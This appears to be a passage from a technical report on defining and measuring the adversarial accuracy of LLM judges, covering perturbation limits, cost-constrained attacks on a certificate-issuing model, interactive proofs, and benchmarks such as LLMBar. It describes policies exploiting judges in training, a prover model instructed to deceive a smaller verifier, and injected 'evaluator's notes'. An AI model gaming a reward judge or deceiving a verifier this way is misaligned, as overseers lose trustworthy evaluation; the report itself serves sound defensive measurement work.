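A perfect score against fixed attacks is little evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who can adapt. Brown and colleagues had warned about this at the start by building a worthless defence that stopped both pixel attacks. It added a little random noise to each picture and reported every answer with total confidence. The L2 attack works by following the boundary between "bird" and "bicycle", and the noise kept moving that boundary. The L-infinity attack relies on small changes in the program's confidence, and there were none. An attacker who knew about either trick could have worked around it.

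Qin and Uesato's entry was serious, but *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, 2019) reports much lower accuracy on a harder test. On ImageNet, a strong attack with full access to the classifier reduced its accuracy to 47%, even though no pixel could change by more than 4/255. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes rather than two. Both measure accuracy under small changes, so neither gives the accuracy against someone who takes a new photograph of a bird.

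The open phase was supposed to provide that figure. After the December 2019 entry, the organisers said they were verifying it and preparing to launch the full contest. There appears to be no published account of a launch. The project's code last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's directory entry, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*. The contest produced a good set of rules, but apparently no one has reported a result under them.

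### Keeping the ball and changing the distance

Some researchers respond to the faults of pixel distances by looking for a distance that matches human perception. If they found one, evaluators could keep the automatic labels and the comparable scores, and the ball would contain every change that people overlook.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a distance called LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. A program feeds two pictures through an image-recognition network, records how strongly the units in each layer respond, rescales the responses and puts them into one long list φ(x) for each picture x. The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists:

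d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

An adversarial example x̃ for a picture x with label y must then satisfy f(x̃) ≠ y and d(x, x̃) ≤ ε. This definition has the same form as before but uses a different distance measure d.

They first asked online workers how noticeable seven kinds of change were, and LPIPS distance agreed well with the answers. They then trained a classifier on attacks limited by LPIPS distance and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack: L2 changes, L-infinity changes, spatial distortion, recolouring and changes made through JPEG compression. Against all five together, the classifier had 32.5% accuracy, although its training had included none of them. A classifier trained only on L2 attacks had 12.3%, and one trained only on L-infinity attacks had 0.5%.

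This is an improvement for pictures, since one limit now covers several kinds of change that used to need separate limits. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) adds some evidence that LPIPS also helps keep labels fixed. Large attacks on a robust classifier tend to change what people see, but as the researchers gave more weight to keeping the LPIPS distance small, the attacks shifted towards changes that didn't affect the correct label.

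Transport distances address another fault of the pixel norms, which can treat a small shift of the image as a large change. They measure how much brightness has to move and how far. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel gives a small transport distance, which fits what a viewer sees. However, a change with a small transport distance can still alter what an image means. Moving a decimal point one place to the left shifts very little ink a very short way, but it divides the number by ten.

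The decimal point shows the limit of every distance based on appearance. LPIPS and transport distances are meant to measure how different two pictures look, but a homework judge must detect anything that makes the answer wrong, however small it looks. Embedding similarity is the equivalent for text, and Frias found that it also misses short edits that reverse the meaning. A better embedding may miss fewer of them, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that an aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, and their proof covers every distance measure, including those a neural network computes.

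A perceptual ball also excludes some attacks that matter for a judge. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out conspicuous patches that fool the classifier without changing what the picture shows, because viewers notice them, but a judge's attacker has no reason to avoid being noticed in this sense. And when a policy writes a new answer, there is still no original to measure from, however good the distance measure is. A perceptual ball is therefore a better stability test for a judge that reads images, but not a substitute for choosing a class of inputs.

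### Limiting cost instead of distance

Sometimes the attacker has a starting input and faces a limit unrelated to appearance. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) study a system in which a language model reads a person's private records and issues a certificate about them. The model might read someone's purchase history and rate their knowledge of electronics from 0 to 10, so that a review site can give more weight to experts. The software fetches the records directly from the shop, so the person can't forge them but can change them by buying things.

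They call the resulting attack the Source-Constrained Adversarial Example problem. Its parts are:

- X, all the inputs that the model could read, and C, the subset of X that a person could bring about through the real source
- S, the distribution of ordinary inputs in C
- f_θ, the model, which gives each input an output from a set Y
- f*, the ground truth, which gives each input in C a set of acceptable outputs
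- c(x, x̂), the cost of turning input x into input x̂, and ε, the attacker's budget.

The attacker receives a random x from S and has to find an x̂ in C such that

c(x, x̂) ≤ ε and f_θ(x̂) ∉ f*(x̂)

The second condition means that the model's output for the new input is not among the acceptable outputs for that input. Suppose 5 and 6 are acceptable scores for a shopper who can spend $20. The shopper buys a $15 mug with a circuit board printed on it. Acceptable scores are still 5 and 6, but the model now gives 8, so the attack succeeds. If the shopper instead buys an $18 soldering kit, the acceptable scores might become 6 and 7, in which case a model that gives 7 has not made an error, even though the score went up.

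This approach handles the earlier objections fairly well. Epsilon-ball evaluation gives the changed input the original's label, which is wrong when a small change alters the correct answer. Here the evaluator determines the acceptable outputs again for x̂, so the cost doesn't need to track meaning and only has to reflect the resources the attacker actually spends. Allowing a set of acceptable outputs also suits essays and ratings, where more than one score may be reasonable. However, somebody has to work out f*(x̂) for inputs that nobody has labelled.

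Breckenridge and colleagues tried the attack on real Amazon purchase histories. The attacker could add purchases but not remove or edit old ones, so they gave every other change an infinite cost. A search program looked for combinations of extra purchases that moved the score from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, away from the correct one. As ground truth, they used ratings of the same history from three of the leading models of 2025, and measured the distance from Qwen's score to the nearest of the three. The histories contained 20 purchases worth $550 on average.

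| Attacker's budget | Average distance from the reference scores, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.45 |
| $20 | 1.24 |
| $100 | 1.75 |

An attacker who could insert any text into the history moved the score as far as they liked without spending anything. Restricting the attacker to real purchases made the system much harder to fool, but spending $20 still caused a noticeable error. Most of the error took little money to cause, and the search did best when it added a single purchase. The model's errors may level off, or the search may have been too simple to find good combinations. Breckenridge and colleagues treat the figures as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could do.

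The ground truth is the weak part of the experiment. The three reference models' ratings differed from each other by one or two points, about as much as the attack moved the score. Measuring from the nearest rating allows for some of this disagreement, but it can't show whether all three models share a mistake. The search also used purchases chosen because they seemed unlikely to change the correct score, such as cheap electronics and items with misleading keywords, but some of the cheap electronics may have been real but slight evidence of expertise.

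The choice of C also depends on how the software works. The system ignored purchases under $10 to stop anyone from flooding the purchase history with tiny ones. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest also ignoring recent purchases, which would force an attacker to plan ahead. Both rules shrink the attacker's set in the working system as well as in the test.

### Choosing for a judge used in training

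For a judge that supplies the reward in training, the natural set of inputs, C in the notation above, is everything the policy can plausibly write that the surrounding software will pass to the judge. There is no starting answer x, so we measure the attacker's effort by the number of samples or training steps needed to find the wrong answer.

Which answers a policy could plausibly produce depends on how much it searches. Suppose one answer in a thousand is blank and the judge accepts blank answers. Someone who draws 16 answers and keeps the best has a 1.6% chance of drawing a blank one. A training run that samples a million answers will include about a thousand blank ones at that rate, and each reward makes the next one more likely. An evaluator can reasonably leave blank answers out of the test if the judge will be used to pick the best of 16 answers, but not if it will be used for training.

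The current policy's ordinary outputs are too narrow to test a judge used in training, because training moves the policy towards answers that it used to write rarely or never. Outputs saved at several points in earlier training runs better indicate what the policy may learn to write, especially if those runs used similar judges. Answers from stronger models also help.

The set of allowed inputs can also be too wide. A program with access to the judge's weights may find a nonsense string that earns full marks, though the policy would need more samples than any training run contains to produce it. The evaluator can compute the probability that the policy assigns to the string and, if it is negligible, report the result separately. The string still exposes a fault in the judge, but it isn't good evidence of how the judge will perform with this policy. That probability may rise, though, as training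 changes the policy.

A test can leave out the inputs a filter would remove only if that filter also runs in practice. For example, if the training software discards every answer without a final number before the judge reads it, the test can leave out such answers too. If only the evaluator's software discards them, the measured accuracy will be too high. Similarly, testing only with plausible-looking answers makes sense when people read enough of the outputs to notice strange ones and would act on what they saw.

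Other uses of the same judge call for other sets of inputs. When the judge picks the best of 16 drafts from a fixed policy, the evaluator should test it on drafts that the policy normally writes. When it grades exams or contest entries from the public, the evaluator should assume unconstrained input, because at least one person will try adding a note addressed to the judge. When it reads bank statements or shop records, the test should allow only changes that someone could actually make, and take into account how hard each one is to make.

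## Defining the judge's adversarial accuracy

Once the evaluator has chosen the permitted outputs, adversarial accuracy can be defined exactly as the share of questions on which the judge's verdict stays correct against a stated attacker with a stated search budget. No single definition is standard. Rando and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on which inputs count as valid attacks on language models or what counts as a success. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls a judge adversarially robust if it withstands deliberate attempts to manipulate its scores, but does not specify the attacker or the budget. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a "robustness rate", the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that preserves the content. A judge that gave the same wrong verdict before and after every edit would have a robustness rate of 100%.

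A usable definition has six parts.

| Part | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Q | 500 school maths problems |
| Permitted outputs | C(q) | Any text of up to 1,000 words that ends in a number |
| Ground truth | t(q, y) | An answer key, compared with the final number |
| Attacker | A | A small language model that writes answers without seeing any verdicts |
| Search budget | b | 50 wrong answers per question |
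| Error counted | | The judge accepts a wrong answer |

Suppose the judge rejects all 50 wrong answers on 455 of the problems and accepts at least one on the other 45. Its adversarial accuracy is 455 / 500, or 91%. The same judge could have a very different adversarial accuracy against another attacker or with a budget of 500 answers per problem.

Most of these parts come from existing work. The average of the attacker's best result over test items comes from Mądry and colleagues' formula. The permitted set with no distance limit, and the rule that people decide each new input's correct label, come from Brown and colleagues' bird-or-bicycle contest. This report combines them for a judge, with the question as the unit and a false acceptance as the error, but the combination is not an established standard.

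The evaluator has to fix the questions so that the attacker can't choose them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an attacker who finds a single misclassified input can submit it repeatedly and drive the error rate as high as they like.

Adversarial accuracy should usually count only false acceptances, because a policy in training gains nothing by making its correct answers look wrong. A judge that rejects everything would then score 100%, so the evaluator should always report the true-positive rate as well.

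### The worst case over all permitted outputs

The strictest version adapts robust accuracy. It replaces the epsilon-ball with the permitted outputs and uses the correct verdict for each output, not a label copied from a starting input:

worst-case accuracy = E over q of [ min over y in C(q) of 1{ J(q, y) = t(q, y) } ]

J(q, y) is the judge's verdict on output y for question q, and E is the average over the questions. Taking the minimum over only the wrong outputs in C(q) restricts the measure to false acceptances.

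Because of the minimum, a judge scores 0 on a question if it accepts even one wrong answer, however hard that answer is to find. With free-form text, there are far too many possible answers for a judge to get all of them right. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10¹⁵⁰ texts of 50 words, so a judge that wrongly accepted only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them would still accept 10⁵⁰. Good and terrible judges are therefore both likely to score 0 on nearly every question, and the measure can't rank them.

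Nobody can compute this figure by testing either, because failing to find a wrong answer that the judge accepts doesn't show that none exists. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a similar problem for images. The full set of inputs that should keep their label depends on human perception and has no precise boundary, so researchers measure the risk inside a small ball around each input instead. The paper constructs a classifier that looks perfectly robust inside the ball but has the highest possible risk over the full set.

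Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, treat the worst case as the real objective. They describe the error that a particular attack causes as a tractable substitute for it, and argue that a developer can end up improving only the substitute. They used other search methods to cut the accuracy of several published defences to nearly zero.

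### Error under a named attacker

An evaluator can instead name the attacker and report what it achieves:

accuracy under attacker A = E over q of [ Pr{ J(q, y_A) = t(q, y_A) } ]

Here y_A is the output that A submits after using its budget b, and the probability is over any randomness in the attacker and the judge. The error under that attacker is one minus this probability. This version gives intermediate values, and anyone with the same attacker can reproduce it. As with robust accuracy, the result is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so a judge with 91% accuracy against a named attacker has at most 91% accuracy in the worst case.

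A named attacker can even raise the judge's accuracy. *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested judges on responses with inserted text meant to influence the verdict, including a fake evaluator's note. The note raised the accuracy of a judge built on Haiku, a small Anthropic model, from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because the judge treated it as evidence against the response. If the attacker could also leave responses unaltered, its best choice would never raise the judge's accuracy above the clean accuracy. An adversarial accuracy higher than the clean accuracy is therefore a sign that the attack was badly chosen.

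The evaluator also has to say how the attacker picks y_A. Suppose a policy writes 16 drafts, the judge accepts three wrong ones, and the draft with the highest score is correct. Best-of-n selection submits the correct draft, so the judge's verdict is right. A tester with the answer key submits one of the three wrong drafts, so the judge's verdict is wrong. On the same drafts, the tester's rule can never give a higher accuracy than best-of-n selection. An evaluator can use the tester's rule to find out whether the policy writes wrong drafts that the judge accepts, and best-of-n selection to find out what the judge's users will receive.

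### A curve of accuracy against budget

A single budget hides how quickly the judge fails. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, make this point about jailbreaks. If one model complies at once and another resists nine attempts before complying on the tenth, both have a 100% attack success rate at ten attempts. They propose plotting the risk at every budget:

risk at budget b = share of trials in which the attack succeeds within b

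For a judge, each trial is a question, and accuracy at budget b is one minus the risk at that budget. The evaluator can plot accuracy against budget for both selection and training by raising the number of drafts or training steps and measuring again.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also summarise each curve by the least computation at which the risk reaches a chosen level, such as 50%, or by infinity if the risk never reaches it. They count arithmetic operations because the computation per attempt varies so much. Against one base model, three kinds of attack all succeeded on every prompt within ten steps, but the average computation needed to reach 50% ranged from about 9 trillion to 59 trillion operations.

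If the attacker makes independent tries, the curve for a judge has a simple formula. Let p_q be the chance that the judge accepts one wrong answer to question q. Then after k wrong tries per question,

accuracy(k) = E over q of [ (1 − p_q)ᵏ ]

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) uses the equivalent formula for a model's chance of solving a problem within k attempts. This formula shows why clean accuracy does not determine adversarial accuracy.

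Two hypothetical judges each accept 2% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, so both have a clean accuracy of 94% on an equal mix of correct and wrong outputs. One, the even judge, has a 2% chance of accepting a wrong answer on every question, independently each time. The other, the patchy judge, accepts 20% of wrong answers on 10% of the questions and none on the rest.

| Wrong tries per question | Even judge | Patchy judge |
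|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 90% | 93% |
| 10 | 82% | 91% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 90% |

After 50 tries, the even judge has not failed on 0.98⁵⁰ of the questions, or about 36%. It first drops below 50% at 35 tries. The patchy judge has failed on almost all of its weak questions after 50 tries, since 0.8⁵⁰ is about 0.00001, but it never drops below 50% because it still answers the other 90% of questions correctly.

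For a given average false-positive rate, a judge's adversarial accuracy is lowest when its errors are spread evenly across questions. It is highest when the errors are concentrated on as few questions as possible. A judge that accepts every wrong answer on 2% of the questions and none on the rest has an adversarial accuracy of 98%, however many times the attacker tries. If the tries on each question are independent, a 2% false-positive rate is therefore compatible with any adversarial accuracy from 36% to 98% at 50 tries.

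This affects how an evaluator should divide a fixed number of gradings among questions. Given one wrong answer to each of 5,000 questions, either judge accepts about 100, so the results don't distinguish the two. Given 50 wrong answers to each of 100 questions, which is also 5,000 gradings, either judge again accepts about 100, but those acceptances fall on about 64 questions for the even judge and about 10 for the patchy one.

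The example counts wrong tries rather than all drafts. A policy that answers 70% of questions correctly has to write about 167 drafts to produce 50 wrong ones, so a budget of 50 drafts can be much smaller than a budget of 50 wrong tries.

Real judges probably lie between these extremes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, on maths problems and jailbreak prompts, the chance of every attempt at a single item failing fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all items, this chance fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, because a few items had tiny success rates. If attempts to fool a judge with wrong answers follow the same pattern, its accuracy will eventually fall as a power of the number of attempts. With an exponent of one half, four times as many attempts would halve the accuracy.

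One model, Llama 3 8B, failed on every prompt within the budget and did not follow a power law. The power law is also hard to detect in a small test, because 50 tries can't distinguish a question with a 1-in-1,000 acceptance rate from one with a rate of zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the acceptance rates of all the questions and extrapolate from it, which needed far fewer samples than fitting the curve directly.

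### Accuracy when the judge may abstain

A judge that may abstain needs two figures, for which Goldwasser and colleagues give formulas. In a judge's terms they are:

clean abstention = Pr over ordinary outputs of [ J abstains ]

adversarial error = Pr over attacked outputs of [ J gives a verdict and the verdict is wrong ]

Their method keeps the sum of the two small with high probability. It sets no fixed limit on abstention from attacked inputs, because abstaining often may be the right response when many inputs are strange. Limiting abstention on ordinary inputs, as the bird-or-bicycle contest does with its 80% rule, is enough to rule out a judge that never answers.

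Papers differ in how they count abstentions when calculating accuracy. Suppose that on 100 attacked outputs a judge gives 30 correct verdicts and 10 wrong ones, and abstains on 60. Its accuracy is 30% if abstentions count as errors, 75% among the outputs it judged, and 90% if abstentions count as safe. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) counts abstentions as errors in one of its tasks. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) minimises the risk on attacked images while fixing the share that the classifier must answer, although its attacks stay within a distance bound. Evaluators should publish all three counts so that readers can calculate any of these accuracies.

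Goldwasser and colleagues found that abstention works better when the classifier sees a whole batch before answering. A classifier that looks at each input separately can't stop an attacker from repeating one error, because the repeated input looks the same every time. In a batch, the repeats form a dense cluster that is missing from the training data, so the classifier can abstain on all of them. A judge used in training could apply the same idea by checking whether thousands of outputs suddenly share an unusual phrase. The proof would not apply to the judge, because it assumes that the correct labels follow a rule from a known and fairly simple class.

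### Soundness and completeness

Computer scientists have a version of the worst case that does not collapse. In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier may ask questions before deciding. In the 1989 definition that *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) restates, the prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier has little. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, state the two required properties as follows:

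- Completeness: there is a prover P such that, for every true claim x, Pr[ V accepts x from P ] ≥ 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: for every prover P and every false claim x, Pr[ V accepts x from P ] ≤ ε_s.

V is the verifier, and ε_c and ε_s are small error rates. Completeness corresponds to a high true-positive rate when the prover is good, and soundness to a low false-positive rate against every possible attacker. Soundness must hold for each false claim separately, so a verifier that accepts one false claim too often isn't sound, even if it does well on other questions.

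In a standard example, a prover claims that two networks of dots and lines differ in structure, meaning that no renaming of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, scrambles the names of its dots and asks the prover which network it picked. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, even a prover with unlimited computing power has to guess, with a 50% chance of being right. A prover making a false claim therefore has about a one in a million chance of answering correctly in all of 20 rounds.

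A false claim can still pass, but only by luck, because the outcome depends on random choices that the prover can't see. This is why the worst-case chance of a false claim passing, over all provers, can be one in a million here, while it is usually 100% for an ordinary LLM judge. Many LLM judges also give random verdicts because they sample their words. But nobody has shown that every wrong answer has a low chance of passing these judges, and an attacker can search for one that passes almost every time.

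Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) explain what a less reliable verifier needs in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Their example is a conference schedule that a language model has labelled conflict-free. The organiser lists every requirement and checks one at random in each round. If the schedule breaks one of four requirements, each check catches it with a probability of at least 1/4, regardless of the model's output. The schedule passes 11 checks with a probability of at most 0.75¹¹, or about 4%.

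People also make mistakes while checking. If q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest chance that the person performs it correctly, the chance of passing is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the organiser rejects after any failed check, and accepts only once the product of the q̄ values is at most δ, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ against every prover. With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, however, q̄ is 0.991, so accepting at δ = 5% takes 332 passed checks. A flawless schedule must also pass all of them, and each check multiplies its guaranteed chance of acceptance by at most 0.9, which reduces it to almost zero.

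An LLM verifier has neither number. It chooses its questions by judgement, so nobody knows how often they would expose a false claim, and there is no known bound on how often it evaluates the replies correctly. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) states that the guarantees don't transfer to such models, which can miss real flaws and reject sound arguments. More rounds don't necessarily help, because a verifier that lacks the knowledge to spot an error in one round probably lacks it in the next. Training provers and verifiers against each other may make answers easier to check, but it doesn't establish that bound.

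For formal problems, program verifiers can provide a worst-case bound on the judge's error. Shu and colleagues use protocols that accept a false claim with probability at most 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. Essays and most scientific arguments have no such protocol, so the evaluator has to measure accuracy against named attackers.

### Tests with a deceptive prover

Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The prover was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the verifier was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, both older models now. The prover received the correct answer and instructions to defend a wrong one. The verifier, which was not told this, could question the prover for up to 12 rounds.

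In the naive version, the prover chose a plausible wrong option and argued for it. The verifier accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). In the strategic version, the instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that the prover should keep up a convincing defence. The verifier then accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.307). Four conversations, three of them in the naive version, ended because the software couldn't parse the prover's replies, and Zhang and colleagues counted all four as rejections.

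Counting only false acceptances as errors, the verifier's adversarial accuracy was therefore 93.9% against the naive prover and 90.9% against the strategic one, each with a budget of one conversation per question. These figures are not a bound on what a better prover could do, or a prediction of what the same prover would achieve with more tries. If the strategic prover had a 9.1% chance of success on every question, accuracy would fall to about 39% after ten independent conversations per question, but if the same 18 questions failed every time, it would stay at 90.9%.

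In separate runs, Sedoc and colleagues used honest provers that sometimes got the answer wrong. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set of expert questions, and these runs used 513 of them.

| Prover / verifier | Benchmark | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
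| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted correct answers far more often than wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was correct. Sedoc and colleagues think it lacked the knowledge to challenge the prover there. When GPT-5.5 was paired with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verifier still accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, but it accepted more than a third of the wrong ones even though nobody was trying to deceive it.

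Haiku also accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes on GPQA Diamond (15%) than of its deliberately wrong answers (6% to 9%), though the comparison is rough because there were only 47 honest mistakes. The likely reason is that honest mistakes fall on questions that are hard for Sonnet and probably for Haiku too, while the deceptive prover had to defend a wrong answer to every question, including many that Haiku could have answered itself. Testing a verifier with attacks on both easy and hard questions can therefore make it look safer than it is on the hard ones, where people most need it.

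### Accuracy on a fixed set of misleading pairs

Some papers instead use "adversarial accuracy" to mean accuracy on a fixed collection of misleading examples, usually LLMBar. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar to test LLM judges. Each of its 419 items has an instruction and two outputs, one of which follows the instruction. In the 319 adversarial items, the other output doesn't follow the instruction but looks attractive, for example because a stronger model wrote it in answer to a similar instruction. The judge picks the better output, so guessing gives 50%.

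To keep the hardest candidates, Zeng and colleagues ran four ChatGPT-based judges on both orders of each pair and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct. They then checked and corrected the remaining pairs by hand. They therefore selected pairs that were difficult for ChatGPT in 2023, without targeting the judges being tested today.

The pairs mislead other models. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the 100 ordinary items and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. ChatGPT scored 32.0% on the adversarial items, partly because of the filtering, but LLaMA-2-70B, which was not used as a filter, scored 32.6%.

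Xu and colleagues report "adversarial accuracy" in this sense. With a 14-billion-parameter model, their method for updating a judge averaged 70.18% over LLMBar's four adversarial subsets, compared with 57.05% for the best baseline. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also uses errors on the adversarial items as a benchmark of robustness and checks its own measures against it.

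A fixed set requires few resources, has carefully checked labels and lets researchers compare judges released years apart. Under the definition above, though, the attacker made only one attempt per question and did not search against the judge being tested. A score of 70% on LLMBar therefore doesn't show how many tries a policy would need to find a wrong answer that this judge accepts.

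## Deciding the correct verdict on each adversarial input

Without an epsilon-ball, the evaluator has no starting label to copy and must grade each answer that the search produces. A search that tries 50 answers to each of 500 questions therefore needs up to 25,000 new verdicts. Grading only the answers that the judge accepts reduces this work, since a rejected answer can't be a false acceptance.

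We can't tell whether an attack succeeded until someone has established the correct verdict. TextFooler, a program that attacks text classifiers, swaps words for synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's answer went from positive to negative. TextFooler counts this as a success, but "negative" is a reasonable label for the new text.

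### Six sources of correct verdicts

| Source | Cost | What it can grade | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert readers | High, because a specialist reads every answer | Proofs, essays, scientific arguments | Overlooks a flaw |
| Rater panel | Moderate, with several paid people per item | Anything that needs no training, such as pictures or tone | Inattention, or real disagreement |
| Exact-match answer key | Almost nothing per answer | Questions with one short final answer | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
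| Unit tests | Little per answer, more to write good tests | Programs with a specified behaviour | Passes wrong programs |
| Formal proof checker | Little per check, much to translate the question | Mathematics and programs in a formal language | Confirms a statement that differs from the question |
| Stronger judge | Low | Almost anything | Shares the tested judge's mistakes |

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), the largest published set of expert verdicts on AI-written proofs, illustrates the first row. Its 13 graders, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to selection, graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. At that pace, 25,000 proofs would take about 20 weeks, so expert grading limits an evaluator to small budgets.

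Two graders read about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each grader errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%. The true figure is higher if graders tend to miss the same flaws, and Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements came from an overlooked error. A grader who overlooks an error labels a wrong proof as correct, so if the judge also accepts the proof, its false acceptance is not counted.

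The graders could also read a summary of possible problems written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The researchers removed these summaries when a language model had selected the proofs, so that the model's blind spots would not affect both the selection and the grading. Anyone evaluating a judge should take the same precaution.

Answer keys mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based matchers on questions with loosely structured answers. Nearly everything they accepted was correct, but they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces such rejections mainly to differences in language, format and notation. If a judge rightly accepts an answer that the key rejects, the evaluator wrongly records a false acceptance.

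An answer key also doesn't show whether the reasoning is correct. OpenAI's o3 scored almost 30% lower when Dekoninck and colleagues required a correct proof as well as a correct final answer. A judge of proofs therefore needs a different ground truth from a judge of final answers.

Unit tests tend to be too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. In one of them, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. An evaluator who used those tests as ground truth would label these wrong repairs correct. Adding tests written by a language model can cause correct repairs to be rejected. In the same study, 61.9% of the model-written tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

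Formal proof checkers such as Lean give the most certain verdicts, but only about the formal statement. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five Lean benchmarks and their variants. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked demonstration of the fault. Some statements left out half of the question, for example by asking for an inequality but not for the cases where equality holds. Others misstated the problem because of Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers. A failed search for a formal proof doesn't show that an answer is wrong, so the checker is better at confirming correct answers than at identifying the wrong ones that an adversarial test needs.

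A stronger judge can supply verdicts for the most tasks, but it is the least independent of the judge under test. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine language models on items with known labels. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If the judge under test shares those errors, the panel will approve the wrong answers that fooled the judge.

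The source of correct verdicts also determines which questions the test can include. An evaluator who relies on an answer key has to leave out essays, advice and most scientific arguments, so a high score on school maths gives little assurance that the judge is accurate on those.

### What people noticed in "imperceptible" images

For pictures, the correct verdict usually comes from a panel of paid raters. Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER, a set of procedures and software for running such panels. They count an altered picture as an adversarial example only if it keeps its correct label and looks about as natural as the original. The original must also have exactly one correct label, and the classifier must get it right. Otherwise an attacker could claim success when the classifier was already wrong about the original, or when it chose a second valid label. To measure naturalness, they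 had raters score pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The average scores for altered and ordinary pictures may differ by no more than 0.2.

The study covered six published attacks. Three recolour a photograph, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. All six targeted the same classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes, starting from 2,966 photographs. The researchers invited 599 people through the recruitment site Prolific. Participants had to pass a colour-vision test and then pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who passed rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures, with six attention checks mixed in. 346 people supplied usable ratings, 17,300 for each kind of picture.

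The first three studies had 61 to 74 participants each. Fazlija and colleagues simulated smaller groups from these data and found that 50 people gave stable averages. They used 50 participants for each diffusion attack.

They used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2 and checks whether the data rule this out. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two sets of pictures look equally real, because the sample may be too small.

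| Attack | Method | Participants | Success against the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Recolouring | 74 | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 61 | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolouring | 61 | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
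| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

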